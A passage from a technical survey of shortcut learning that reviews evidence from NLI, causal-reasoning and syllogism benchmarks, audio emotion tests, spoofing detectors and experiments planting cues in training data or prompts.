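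GPT-4's largest drop, of 31 points, came from adding a negation. This result is harder to interpret than the HANS results. Yuan and colleagues keep the original label because the added statements are true. But NLI models learn to label a hypothesis "neutral" if it contains information that the premise lacks, and a premise about the Old Testament implies nothing about green and red. A careful reader might therefore choose "neutral" where the original label was "implied". Some of the drop does look like the result of a shortcut, since GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often, which neither reading of the task justifies. Human scores on the same sentences would help to show how much of the drop comes from a shortcut and how much from ambiguous labels. The style results have a similar weakness, because an automatic rewrite can change the meaning.

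Adding a negation to film reviews made models more likely to answer "negative". The same cue therefore made models favour a different answer in each task. This agrees with Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Exploring and Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Generative Large Language Models* that large language models learn correlations between a task, a cue and a label, not just between a cue and a label.

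Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt. When Yuan and colleagues put three ordinary MNLI examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on conflicting overlap examples fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, but with examples from HANS it was 90.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80% to 94% on conflicting constituent examples but lowered it from 73.5% to 61.3% on conflicting subsequence examples. LLaMA3-70B rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on the conflicting constituent examples, while its accuracy on the aligned ones fell from 83.9% to 48.5%. As with BERT-base, much of the apparent gain came from answering "implied" less often.

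Yuan and colleagues also report that larger models rely on shortcuts more, the opposite of what Bandel and colleagues found. The evidence is clear for LLaMA2 with worked examples in the prompt, where accuracy on conflicting overlap examples fell from 75.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 48.5% for the 13-billion one and 3.6% for the 70-billion one. Larger models may be quicker to pick up patterns from the examples in a prompt, including misleading ones. Without worked examples, the largest LLaMA2 did better than the smallest on all three kinds of conflicting example. LLaMA3-70B did worse than its 8-billion-parameter version on two kinds and better on one, so size doesn't have one fixed effect on shortcuts.

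### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that researchers rarely use NLI benchmarks for large language models, so HANS scores for recent systems are scarce. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) tested GPT-4o without worked examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. They also fine-tuned BERT ten times, and it averaged 52% on HANS and 84% on MNLI. BERT answered "implied" to 94.7% of the HANS examples. GPT-4o's 82% is lower than GPT-4's average of roughly 90% on the three HANS parts of Shortcut Suite, but the prompts and samples differed, so the gap isn't evidence that GPT-4o is worse.

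Min and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model answer "not implied" more often. This helps on HANS, where models tend to answer "implied" too readily. Anyone who looked only at HANS would have thought the graphs improved the model's understanding.

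Small models can still score close to chance (50%) on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a recent model with about a billion parameters.

Syllogisms provide another test in which a shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion that doesn't follow. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers of 14 models with both logical validity and believability. Six models were right about validity more than 95% of the time. The answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, matched validity 47.4 points more often than believability, and their agreement with believability was close to chance. A sound reasoner should show this low agreement in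 a test of logic, although the paper treats it as a weakness. Llama 3.2 3B's answers instead matched believability 14.5 points more often than validity. The shortcut apparently still misled the weakest models but not the best.

### Perturbed problems and public generators

For reasoning tasks, researchers often use a program to generate new problems, so that models can't have memorised the answers. They can then delete or change parts of each problem and check whether the answers change as they should. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLADDER, a 2023 generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action makes an outcome more likely. Current reasoning models regularly score over 90% on CLADDER.

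Clarke and colleagues found that many questions have a much simpler solution. For questions about the average effect of an action, it's almost always enough to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, answered 87% of all questions correctly from such surface features. Four open language models that had probably seen little or nothing of CLADDER answered 52–64% correctly before fine-tuning. All four exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

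The researchers then deleted information from the questions and tested five leading models on what remained. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal structure lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. As with other partial-input tests, the models may not use the remaining cues when the question is complete. A sound reasoner who doesn't know the causal structure might also assume the simplest one and often be right.

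Their other perturbations left the necessary information in place. GPT-5.2 normally answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy over 100 attempts to about 0%. It answered another question, nearly identical apart from the variables' names, correctly only 8% of the time, and deleting any of several minor words raised this to almost 100%. A model that works out the causal structure and calculates the answer would probably not be this sensitive. The "hard-working" result is less striking if the word also occurs elsewhere in the question, because the deletion would leave one variable with two names.

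On CounterBench, another set of causal questions with similar phrasing, all the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, or about chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned patterns specific to CLADDER. But the random forest they had trained on CLADDER's surface features reached 79.1% on CounterBench. If the language models had learned the same patterns, they should have done better too, so Clarke and colleagues infer that they rely on other features, which nobody has identified. The forest's score also means that surface patterns help predict the answers on CounterBench, so even a high score on it would be weak evidence of causal reasoning.

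The models may have picked up the generator's patterns during training. CLADDER and its sample questions have been public since 2023, and copies have spread across many repositories. Clarke and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini produced text in CLADDER's style without being asked to. Fresh questions from the generator protect against memorised answers, but they follow the same patterns, so a model that has learned those patterns still has an advantage. Clarke and colleagues can't prove that any particular model saw the data, because its developers don't publish their training sets. Newer models scored higher, but better reasoning would produce the same trend.

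The same problem is worse for HANS, which has been public since 2019 and has only thirty basic sentence patterns. BERT needed just 30,000 similar examples to get a perfect score. A modern model's high HANS score is therefore weaker evidence than RoBERTa's was in 2022, when the researchers knew what data the model had been fine-tuned on. A low score is still informative, because any exposure to the test should have raised it.

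Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a generator and its questions private. Where that isn't possible, they recommend training a simple model on the public data and reporting its score next to those of the language models. On CLADDER, the language models' scores would be compared with the random forest's 87%.

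## Controlled tests for speech and audio models

In a controlled test set for text, a researcher can change one word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. Recordings don't allow such clean edits, because the words, voice, room and microphone all shape the same waveform. Changing a spoken word means recording or synthesising it again, which also alters the rhythm and pitch around it. Raising a speaker's pitch to make them sound excited may make them sound like someone else, and filtering out background noise removes some of the speech. If a model then gives a different answer, any of these side effects could be the reason.

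To limit the problem, some researchers have actors or a speech synthesiser say the same words in different tones of voice. Others edit only the parts of a recording where nobody is speaking.

### Emotion in the words and in the voice

People who sound happy often say happy things, so a model can seem to recognise emotion in a voice when it is using only the words. Some older emotion datasets prevent this by having actors read fixed, neutral sentences. In CREMA-D, 91 actors read the same 12 sentences in six emotions. In other datasets, the words can still reveal the emotion. For SAVEE, four men each read 15 sentences per emotion, but only three of the 15 were the same for every emotion. A model could learn which emotion goes with each of the other sentences and ignore the voice. MELD consists of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, where the lines usually fit the mood of the scene.

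Audio language models have a further reason to favour words, because developers usually build them from text-only language models. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, combined recordings from eleven emotion datasets into a benchmark called LISTEN. It has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion, in four conditions:

- **Neutral words** (3,428 questions): actors say sentences like "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice.
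- **Matching words** (3,155): the words and the voice express the same emotion.
- **Conflicting words** (381): the speaker is being sarcastic, so the words suggest one emotion and the voice another.
- **No words** (975): the speaker only laughs, sighs or makes a similar sound.

In the three conditions with words, Chen and colleagues gave the models the transcript alone, the recording alone, or both. Whenever a model received the recording, the right answer was the emotion in the voice. The table shows percent accuracy for the three conditions in that order.

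| Model | Neutral words | Matching words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6 / 34.9 / 41.7 | 38.8 / 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 36.9 / 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5 / 25.6 / 24.6 | 36.6 / 30.7 / 38.9 | 33.1 / 35.8 / 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 85.4 / 29.3 / 25.3 | 38.7 / 42.4 / 43.1 | 34.6 / 37.4 / 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 85.4 / 34.0 / 19.8 | 36.4 / 36.6 / 38.6 | 34.0 / 38.5 / 39.1 | 22.7 |
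| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 81.2 / 16.5 / 15.2 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 31.0 / 36.0 / 36.0 | 22.7 |
| Always the commonest emotion | 100 / 16.9 / 16.9 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 26.5 | 39.0 / 39.0 / 39.0 | 32.6 |

The high scores on neutral transcripts mean very little because the right answer there is always "neutral", and the scores only measure how often a model gave that answer.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe speech and make little use of how it sounds. Their best evidence comes from the neutral sentences. Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on these from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though the model could already get every word from the recording. Three other models lost between one and four points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven.

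The comparison between neutral and matching words is less convincing. A model can gain points just by favouring a common emotion, so Chen and colleagues compute a baseline for each model,

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i and qᵢ is the share of questions for which i is right. This is what the model would score on average if somebody shuffled its answers among the questions. From recordings alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22 points above its baseline with neutral words and 21 points above it with matching words, so emotional words didn't help it at all. Qwen2.5-Omni was about 23 points above its baseline in both conditions, whereas Baichuan's margin rose from 5 points to 20. The recordings and the sets of emotions also differ between the conditions, so these margins are only roughly comparable.

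The sarcastic recordings should be the most informative because they are the conflicting examples. But only Gemini 2.5 Pro, given both the recording and the transcript, scored noticeably higher than the 39.0% a model would get by always answering with the most common emotion. With 381 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points, so even that lead may be due to chance.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model relies on the words here, because with ten emotions to choose from, a wrong answer may match neither the words nor the voice. In HANS, which has only two labels, every wrong answer on a conflicting example is the one the shortcut would give. A better measure for the emotion test would be the share of answers that name the emotion in the words.

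The errors suggest that the recordings did affect the models. Given only the transcripts of sarcastic lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly answered "happiness", "neutral", "surprise" or "sadness". Given the recordings, it often answered "ridicule" or "frustration". The researchers had also reworded the questions to focus on the voice rather than the words, which may account for some of the difference.

In the condition without words, every model scored lower than it would have by always picking the most common emotion, and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled most kinds of sound "neutral". Words can't have misled the models there. Chen and colleagues suggest that models default to "neutral" when they have no words to rely on, but the models may just be bad at recognising emotion from sound. The low scores with neutral words could have the same cause. A model would do badly on LISTEN whether it can't recognise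 an angry voice or recognises it but relies on the words instead.

### Recognising a tone and using it

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, separated the two failures. They tested audio language models as automatic judges. Developers use these judges to decide which of two spoken replies from a voice assistant is better. In an invented example, a user says "They moved my appointment again". An apology and a quick fix may be better if the user sounds angry, while sympathy may be better if the user sounds sad.

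The test used 189 sentences, each spoken by a speech synthesiser in two contrasting emotions. A language model wrote a suitable reply for each emotion. The judge received one spoken version at a time, along with both replies, and had to choose between the replies. As in Niven and Kao's test with negated claims, a judge that ignores the emotion and chooses the same reply for both versions scores exactly 50%.

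A harder task used 500 conversations in which a user becomes frustrated after the assistant fails to do something. The conversations come in two versions with the same words, but the frustration starts after a different failure in each. The right reply addresses the failure that caused the frustration.

In an easier format, the judge received both versions of the audio and matched them to the two replies. The table shows accuracy for five of the 11 judges when the prompt told them to pay attention to the user's emotion.

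| Judge | Sentences, one version | Sentences, both versions | Conversations, one version | Conversations, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |

The Gemini models could often tell the two versions of a sentence apart, but did much worse when given one version at a time. Some drop is expected, because a judge with both versions can compare two uncertain impressions. According to signal detection theory, a listener who scores 91% with both versions and has no general preference for either reply should score about 83% with one. Gemini-3-Pro scored only 65.3%, so losing the comparison doesn't fully explain the drop.

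To locate the failures, Miller and colleagues also asked each judge to identify the emotion in the recording and, separately, to choose the reply when told the emotion in writing. A judge that answers both questions correctly but still chooses the wrong reply from the recording has both necessary skills but fails to combine them. Gemini-3-Pro failed this way on 19% of the single-sentence items, or 26% of those where it answered both questions correctly. DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model, failed on 51% of the items where it answered both correctly, about what random guessing would produce.

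GPT-4o had a different weakness. It more often failed to recognise the emotion, and it answered both questions correctly and chose the right reply in only 37% of cases. When a judge chose the right reply but failed one of the questions, Miller and colleagues call this a shortcut or an accident. Many of these may be accidents, because guessing between two replies gives the right one half the time.

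The prompt also affected accuracy. Without the instruction to attend to emotion, Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy with one version of a sentence was 55.2%, ten points lower than with it. Some of the model's apparent insensitivity to tone therefore comes from not being told that tone is relevant. This is still a problem for a model that judges ordinary conversations, where no one says that tone matters.

Five people also tried each task with one version at a time. Their accuracy on the sentences ranged from 62% to 100%, so the emotion in some of the synthetic voices may be hard to hear, and Gemini-3-Pro's 65.3% isn't clearly below human level. On the conversations, people scored between 88% and 92%, while no judge exceeded 54.5%. The conversation results are much stronger evidence that the judges miss something people can hear.

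The question about emotion is very strict in the conversations, though, because a judge has to name the user's emotion correctly at every turn. If a conversation had five user turns, a judge that was right 90% of the time on each would name all five emotions correctly in only 59% of conversations. So it is hard to tell how often the judges failed on the conversations because they couldn't recognise the frustration.

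Miller and colleagues used synthetic voices because the human actors in their source dataset often expressed the emotions ambiguously. When they repeated the sentence test with the actors' recordings, the mix of failures was almost the same. The synthetic voices therefore don't seem to have caused the results, although actors may express emotion differently from people in everyday speech.

### Silence in recordings of real and fake speech

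The best-known example of editing the parts of a recording without speech comes from work on spoofing detectors, which try to tell real speech from fake. Much of this work uses datasets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges on the task. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same share of real recordings as it accepts of fake ones. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

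*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* measured how well silence distinguishes real from synthetic speech in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset. A small neural network given only the length of the silence at the start of each recording had an equal error rate of 15.1%. The real recordings often start and end with a pause, whereas text-to-speech systems start speaking at once because their developers usually trim silence from the training recordings.

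Three stronger networks, which received the audio, had error rates between 5.9% and 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silence from the training and test recordings, the rates rose to between 26% and 27%. The networks still received all of the speech, but their error rates were now higher than that of the small network, which had received only the length of a pause.

The networks trained on trimmed recordings had still learned something from the speech. Their error rates were below 9% on the development set, where the length of the silence is a weaker clue. What they had learned evidently didn't carry over to the evaluation set, which contains fakes from other synthesis systems. For a network trained on untrimmed recordings, trimming only the test recordings raised the error rate from 7.4% to 35.3%, which is direct evidence that the network relied on the silence.

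The organisers of the next challenge ran a similar test without telling the participants. As *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes, the test data included a set of recordings with all the stretches without speech cut out by a program. The ten best detectors did substantially worse on these recordings. Their performance fell most on text-to-speech and less on voice conversion, which changes the voice in an existing recording and keeps its pauses. This would be expected if the detectors relied on the length of the silence.

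Removing the pauses made detectors notably worse at catching replay attacks, in which someone plays a recording of the victim through a loudspeaker. This result was more surprising because playing and re-recording speech doesn't change how long the pauses are, so their length can't reveal the attack. The detectors may have used the background sound in the pauses, or the cuts may have damaged the recordings in some other way.

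The sound of the silence can be legitimate evidence. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* points out that a recorded silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a speech synthesiser probably can't imitate perfectly. The paper therefore objects only to differences in the length of the silence. But an attacker can easily cut the silence off, so a detector that relies on it is fragile. Researchers still use the hidden recordings to prevent detectors from exploiting the silence, as in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026), which includes them among its test sets.

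### A formal distinction between shortcuts and domain shift

Detectors can also do badly on new recordings because of domain shift, a change in conditions that would hurt any detector, such as distortion by a telephone line. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, proposed a way to tell the two problems apart. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, with three kinds of influence on a recording:

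- **Synthesis traces (Z)** are the marks that speech synthesis itself leaves in the sound, such as irregularities in the timing of the sound waves. These are the core feature.
- **Pipeline habits (C_d)** are incidental choices by the people who produced the fakes, such as trimming the silence or setting a certain volume.
- **Channel effects (C_i)** come from telephone lines, compression and the like, and are unrelated to whether the speech is real.

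In this scheme, a detector takes a shortcut if two conditions hold. First, a pipeline habit is associated with the label in the training data. Second, the detector's internal representation of a recording depends on that habit even among recordings with the same synthesis traces. If the habit then becomes less common among fakes, the detector fails. Domain shift, by contrast, usually involves a change in the channel effects.

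The scheme requires some judgement to separate synthesis traces from pipeline habits, since both come from the way the fake was made. The background noise in a silence, for example, could be either. The second condition is also slightly too broad, because a representation can contain information that the final classifier never uses. Rubio and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by also measuring how edits affect the detector's decisions.

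They checked the first condition by comparing eleven acoustic properties of real and fake recordings. In ASVspoof 2019, the properties related to silence separated the two classes clearly. For the second condition, they edited the test recordings and computed

δ = (cost after the edit − clean cost) / clean cost.

The cost is a weighted sum of two error rates: the share of real recordings the detector rejects and the share of fakes it accepts. The decision threshold stays at the value that was best for the unedited recordings. For example, if an edit raises the cost from 0.2 to 0.3, δ is 0.5.

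Some of the edits removed a band of frequencies, added noise or changed the volume. The most important ones added four seconds of digital silence or white noise to the start or end of a recording. Rubio and colleagues argue that this padding can't remove the traces of synthesis from the speech, so a detector that uses only those traces should be unaffected.

### What the padding did

The researchers tested five versions of a detector built on XLS-R, a large pretrained speech network. They trained three on ASVspoof 2019 alone and two on both that dataset and the newer ASVspoof 5. They trained some versions with RawBoost, which adds artificial distortions to the recordings, and the others with a longer series of random changes that included trimming the silence. The table gives the results on ASVspoof 2019 when four seconds of digital silence are added to the start of each recording. The costs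 after padding are calculated from the clean cost and δ.

| Training | Clean cost | δ, only fakes padded | Cost, only fakes padded | δ, all padded | Cost, all padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, RawBoost, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 63.07 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data, random changes with trimming | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
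| Both datasets, RawBoost | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 | 14.94 | 0.10 |
| Both datasets, random changes with trimming | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The four kinds of padding raised the second detector's cost from 0.004 to between about 0.18 and 0.27, an increase of 43 to 66 times the clean cost. On the usual scale, a detector that accepts every recording as real has a cost of 1, so the padding made a nearly perfect detector mediocre but not useless. With padded fakes, it still had a lower cost than the detector trained on the same data with trimming.

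The absolute costs don't support the claim that the detectors trained with trimming no longer depend on the silence at all. Rubio and colleagues base this claim on those detectors' values of δ, which are near zero or negative. But padding the fakes raised the cost of the third detector by 0.10, about as much as it raised the cost of the fourth, whose δ is 15.6.

Padding only the fakes lowered the fifth detector's cost, but it did much worse when the researchers padded all the recordings, real and fake. With white noise at the start, δ was 2.47, which puts the cost at about 0.91, close to the cost of accepting every recording. The detector seems to have associated long padding with fakes, so it began to reject real recordings as well.

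Dividing by the clean cost also affects comparisons between datasets. On ASVspoof 2021, where the organisers had changed the silences in the real recordings, the second detector's δ for padded fakes fell from 63.73 to 0.57. Rubio and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortcut no longer worked there. But the detector's clean cost on that dataset was 0.302, so its cost still rose by 0.17, compared with about 0.25 on ASVspoof 2019. δ works better for comparing several audio edits using one detector and one dataset, because the clean cost stays the same.

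A large δ doesn't prove that a detector uses a shortcut. Removing all frequencies below 2,000 hertz harmed four of the five detectors more than any padding did. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of legitimate evidence, since much of the information in speech lies in that range. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on knowledge about speech rather than the size of δ.

For comparison, Rubio and colleagues looked at telephone and internet codecs, which compress speech for transmission. The codecs raised the costs of the second and third detectors by similar proportions, whereas padding had affected the two detectors' δ values very differently. They consider a similar increase across detectors typical of domain shift.

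### Is four seconds of silence a fair test?

Four seconds is far longer than the silences in the training data. A detector might therefore fail on padded recordings because they are unlike its training examples, even if it hasn't learned to associate silence with the label "real".

The detector's input length raises another problem. Rubio and colleagues cut or extended every recording to 64,600 samples, or about four seconds, and four seconds of padding takes up 64,000 of those. If they padded first and then kept only the beginning, less than 0.04 seconds of the original recording would remain. Fixed inputs of this length are common in the field. The two standard detectors provided for the latest challenge also take four seconds of audio (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*).

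The padding probably hadn't pushed out all the speech. A detector that received only padding couldn't distinguish real from fake, so its detection cost should be at least about 1 on the usual scale. The second detector's cost was 0.26 with all recordings padded. It may still have received less speech than before.

The direction of the errors also supports the shortcut explanation for this detector. Its cost was almost the same whether the researchers padded only the fakes or all the recordings, so nearly all the new errors were fakes that it accepted as real. Real recordings in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences, so a detector that relies on silence should mistake padded fakes for real recordings. Unfamiliar input could have caused errors in either direction, and it apparently had the opposite effect on the fifth detector. The earlier trimming experiments, which added nothing to the recordings,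 point to the same shortcut.

A fairer test would use padding no longer than the pauses in the training data. Researchers could also swap the silences between real and fake recordings, so that each recording had a familiar kind of silence, but one associated with the opposite label. If a detector then misclassified recordings according to their silences, neither unusual input nor missing speech could explain the errors.

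### What ASVspoof 5 changed

The organisers knew about the silence problem when they designed the next dataset. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe steps to make real and fake recordings more alike in volume, total length and the length of the silence at either end. For the evaluation set, the organisers removed the silence at the start and end of every recording. The real speech in earlier datasets came mostly from about 100 people recorded in one studio-like room, whereas ASVspoof 5 uses audiobook readings by about 2,000 volunteers, who recorded themselves at home or in an office with their own equipment.

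Rubio and colleagues found that the silence-related differences between real and fake speech had nearly vanished from this evaluation set but remained in the training set. Adding that training set to the 2019 data made real and fake speech even easier to separate by silence and by some measures of loudness. The detector trained on both datasets with RawBoost was less sensitive to padding than the one trained on the 2019 data alone, but its detection cost still rose from 0.006 to about 0.12 when the fakes were padded with noise at the start. It was more sensitive to added noise, possibly because the new data contained stronger loudness cues.

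Anyone who trains a detector on ASVspoof 5 therefore has to deal with the silence, and trimming it can worsen performance. On ASVspoof 2019, the clean cost was 0.203 for the detector whose training included trimming and 0.004 for its RawBoost counterpart. Part of this difference arose because the RawBoost detector used the silence to improve its accuracy. Other changes to the training recordings, such as added echo and background noise, may also have contributed, since the detector trained with trimming also had the higher cost on ASVspoof 2021, at 0.442 compared with 0.302.

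## Training experiments that plant or remove a shortcut

A training experiment can isolate the effect of a single cue by changing only that cue, which the comparison of spoofing detectors trained with and without trimming could not do. Researchers add a known cue to the training data at a chosen strength, train a model, and compare its accuracy on test examples where the cue agrees with the correct label and on examples where it conflicts. If they also train a model on the same data without the cue, any difference between the two models beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the cue.

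A correlation in existing data can't show whether a model relies on a particular word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, calculate that the odds of a contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. A model that often answers "contradiction" to such examples may be reacting to the word, to another feature those sentences share, or to their meaning. When researchers instead insert a word at random, with a probability that depends only on the label, the word has no link to anything else in the text.

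### Words, styles and topics

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven cues in three datasets: Yelp reviews with one to five stars, texts from Go Emotions labelled neutral, amusement, joy or excitement, and beer reviews rated for how the beer feels in the mouth. The cues were of three kinds:

- **Occurrence:** the word "honestly", any of 15 similar phrases such as "frankly speaking", or a sentence saying that the author wrote the review in a certain country or city.
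- **Style:** formal or casual language, or imitations of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrote the texts.
- **Concept:** an added passage about the beer's aroma instead of its appearance, or an added aroma review with the same rating as the main review.

At the shortcut's full strength, the word "honestly" appeared in none of the one-star Yelp training reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. One test set had the same pattern and another reversed it. The table shows how many points lower the F1-score, averaged over the classes, was on the reversed set.

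| Cue | Dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| "Honestly" | Go Emotions | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Similar phrases | Yelp | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| Similar phrases | Go Emotions | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Country or city | Yelp | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Country or city | Go Emotions | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
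| Formal or casual | Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| Formal or casual | Go Emotions | 49.1 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| Author's style | Yelp | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Author's style | Go Emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Aroma or appearance | Beer | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Matching aroma rating | Beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

BERT relied on every cue. When the cue was the word "honestly" in Go Emotions, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. The place names in the test sets did not occur in the training data, which shows that BERT had learned the country-or-city cue as a category.

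The Llama models, also fine-tuned on these data, mostly lost fewer points than BERT. Place names barely affected their scores, but changes of style lowered them by more than 30 points on Go Emotions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model detect subtle features, including misleading ones. The style results are less certain than the others because rewriting can change the meaning, and the researchers concede that a middling review may no longer deserve its original rating once it is rewritten.

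Llama 2 13B's drop of 56 points is the largest in the table, but it wasn't statistically significant, so the results probably varied a lot between runs. Llama 2 7B's drop of only 4 points may also be misleading. It scored just 51 on the aligned test set, compared with BERT's 63, so it may have learned less about both the cue and the ratings.

These drops show that the models used the cue, but not that they used it too much. A review's text doesn't fully determine its stars, so even the best classifier for these training data would use "honestly" to help choose between four and five stars. With equal numbers of each rating, a rule that answers "five" when the word is present and "one" when it's absent would get 40% of the aligned Yelp examples right and none of the conflicting ones. BERT got 63% and 36%, so it also used the rest of the text.

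### Cues in the prompt

A model can also pick up a planted cue from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* with the GPT-2 and OPT families of language models. They gave each model four labelled reviews and added a trigger to those with one label, such as positive. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label, so a model that had connected the trigger with "positive" would misjudge negative reviews.

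The larger GPT-2 model's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% when the trigger was a single word. Guessing would give an expected 50%, so the trigger was leading the model to wrong answers.

Two controls support this explanation. Adding the trigger only to the test reviews changed accuracy by less than 4 points, and adding it only to the prompt changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly all cases. The large drops occurred only when the trigger was in both places, so they can't be due to the added text making the reviews harder to read.

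Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to take such shortcuts, but their results for OPT are less consistent. The table gives the drop in percentage points for film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) and a task that involves finding the director's name in a sentence about a film.

| OPT model | SST-2, word | SST-2, sentence | CR, sentence | Director's name, word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
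| 1.3 billion parameters | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 | 6.8 |
| 13 billion | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 6.6 |

The largest model lost the most on SST-2 but the least in the other two columns. The director task used a different kind of trigger, placed around the name in the prompt and around an actor's name in the test sentence, so its position varied. With film reviews, too, a trigger at a random position caused a smaller drop than one at a fixed position, and triggers at the end caused the largest. Repeating the trigger increased the drop, while giving the model more examples generally reduced it.

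Choosing better examples didn't remove the vulnerability. Prompts of all qualities remained vulnerable, and the main experiments already used the ten that worked best on ordinary reviews. Biblical and Shakespearean style also worked as triggers, which makes the result more relevant to real prompts, since few people would write "This is a shortcut" after a review.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

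Shaib and colleagues planted a cue in the grammar of training data for OLMo-2. They made 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, giving each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording deliberately vague, so that a sentence about a country, for example, said that the subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the answer. After training, OLMo-2 completed facts less accurately when they appeared in an unfamiliar sentence pattern.

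They then replaced the words with synonyms, antonyms or random words while keeping the sequence. They also paraphrased the sentences, which changed the sequence but kept the meaning. For each type of fact, the table gives accuracy with the pattern that type had in training, followed by accuracy with the pattern of another type.

| Wording | OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | OLMo-2, 13 billion parameters |
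|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% / 42% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% / 40% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% / 41% | 93% / 56% |
| Random words | 24% / 25% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 84% / 50% |

Antonyms barely reduced accuracy in the familiar grammatical pattern, so the models made little use of the linking phrase's meaning. But random words with the same parts of speech reduced accuracy to 13–24%, so besides the pattern, the models must also have needed the sentence to be fluent or some of its words to be familiar.

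The vague wording also makes the drop between patterns hard to interpret. During training, little except the pattern and the subject indicated whether the answer should be a country or a genre. A model that has learned to give a genre after a certain pattern is responding as it was trained to, and "shares an established relationship with" gives it no reason to name a country. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can tie a pattern to a subject area, but it is weaker evidence that the model would still follow the pattern if the wording made the question clear.

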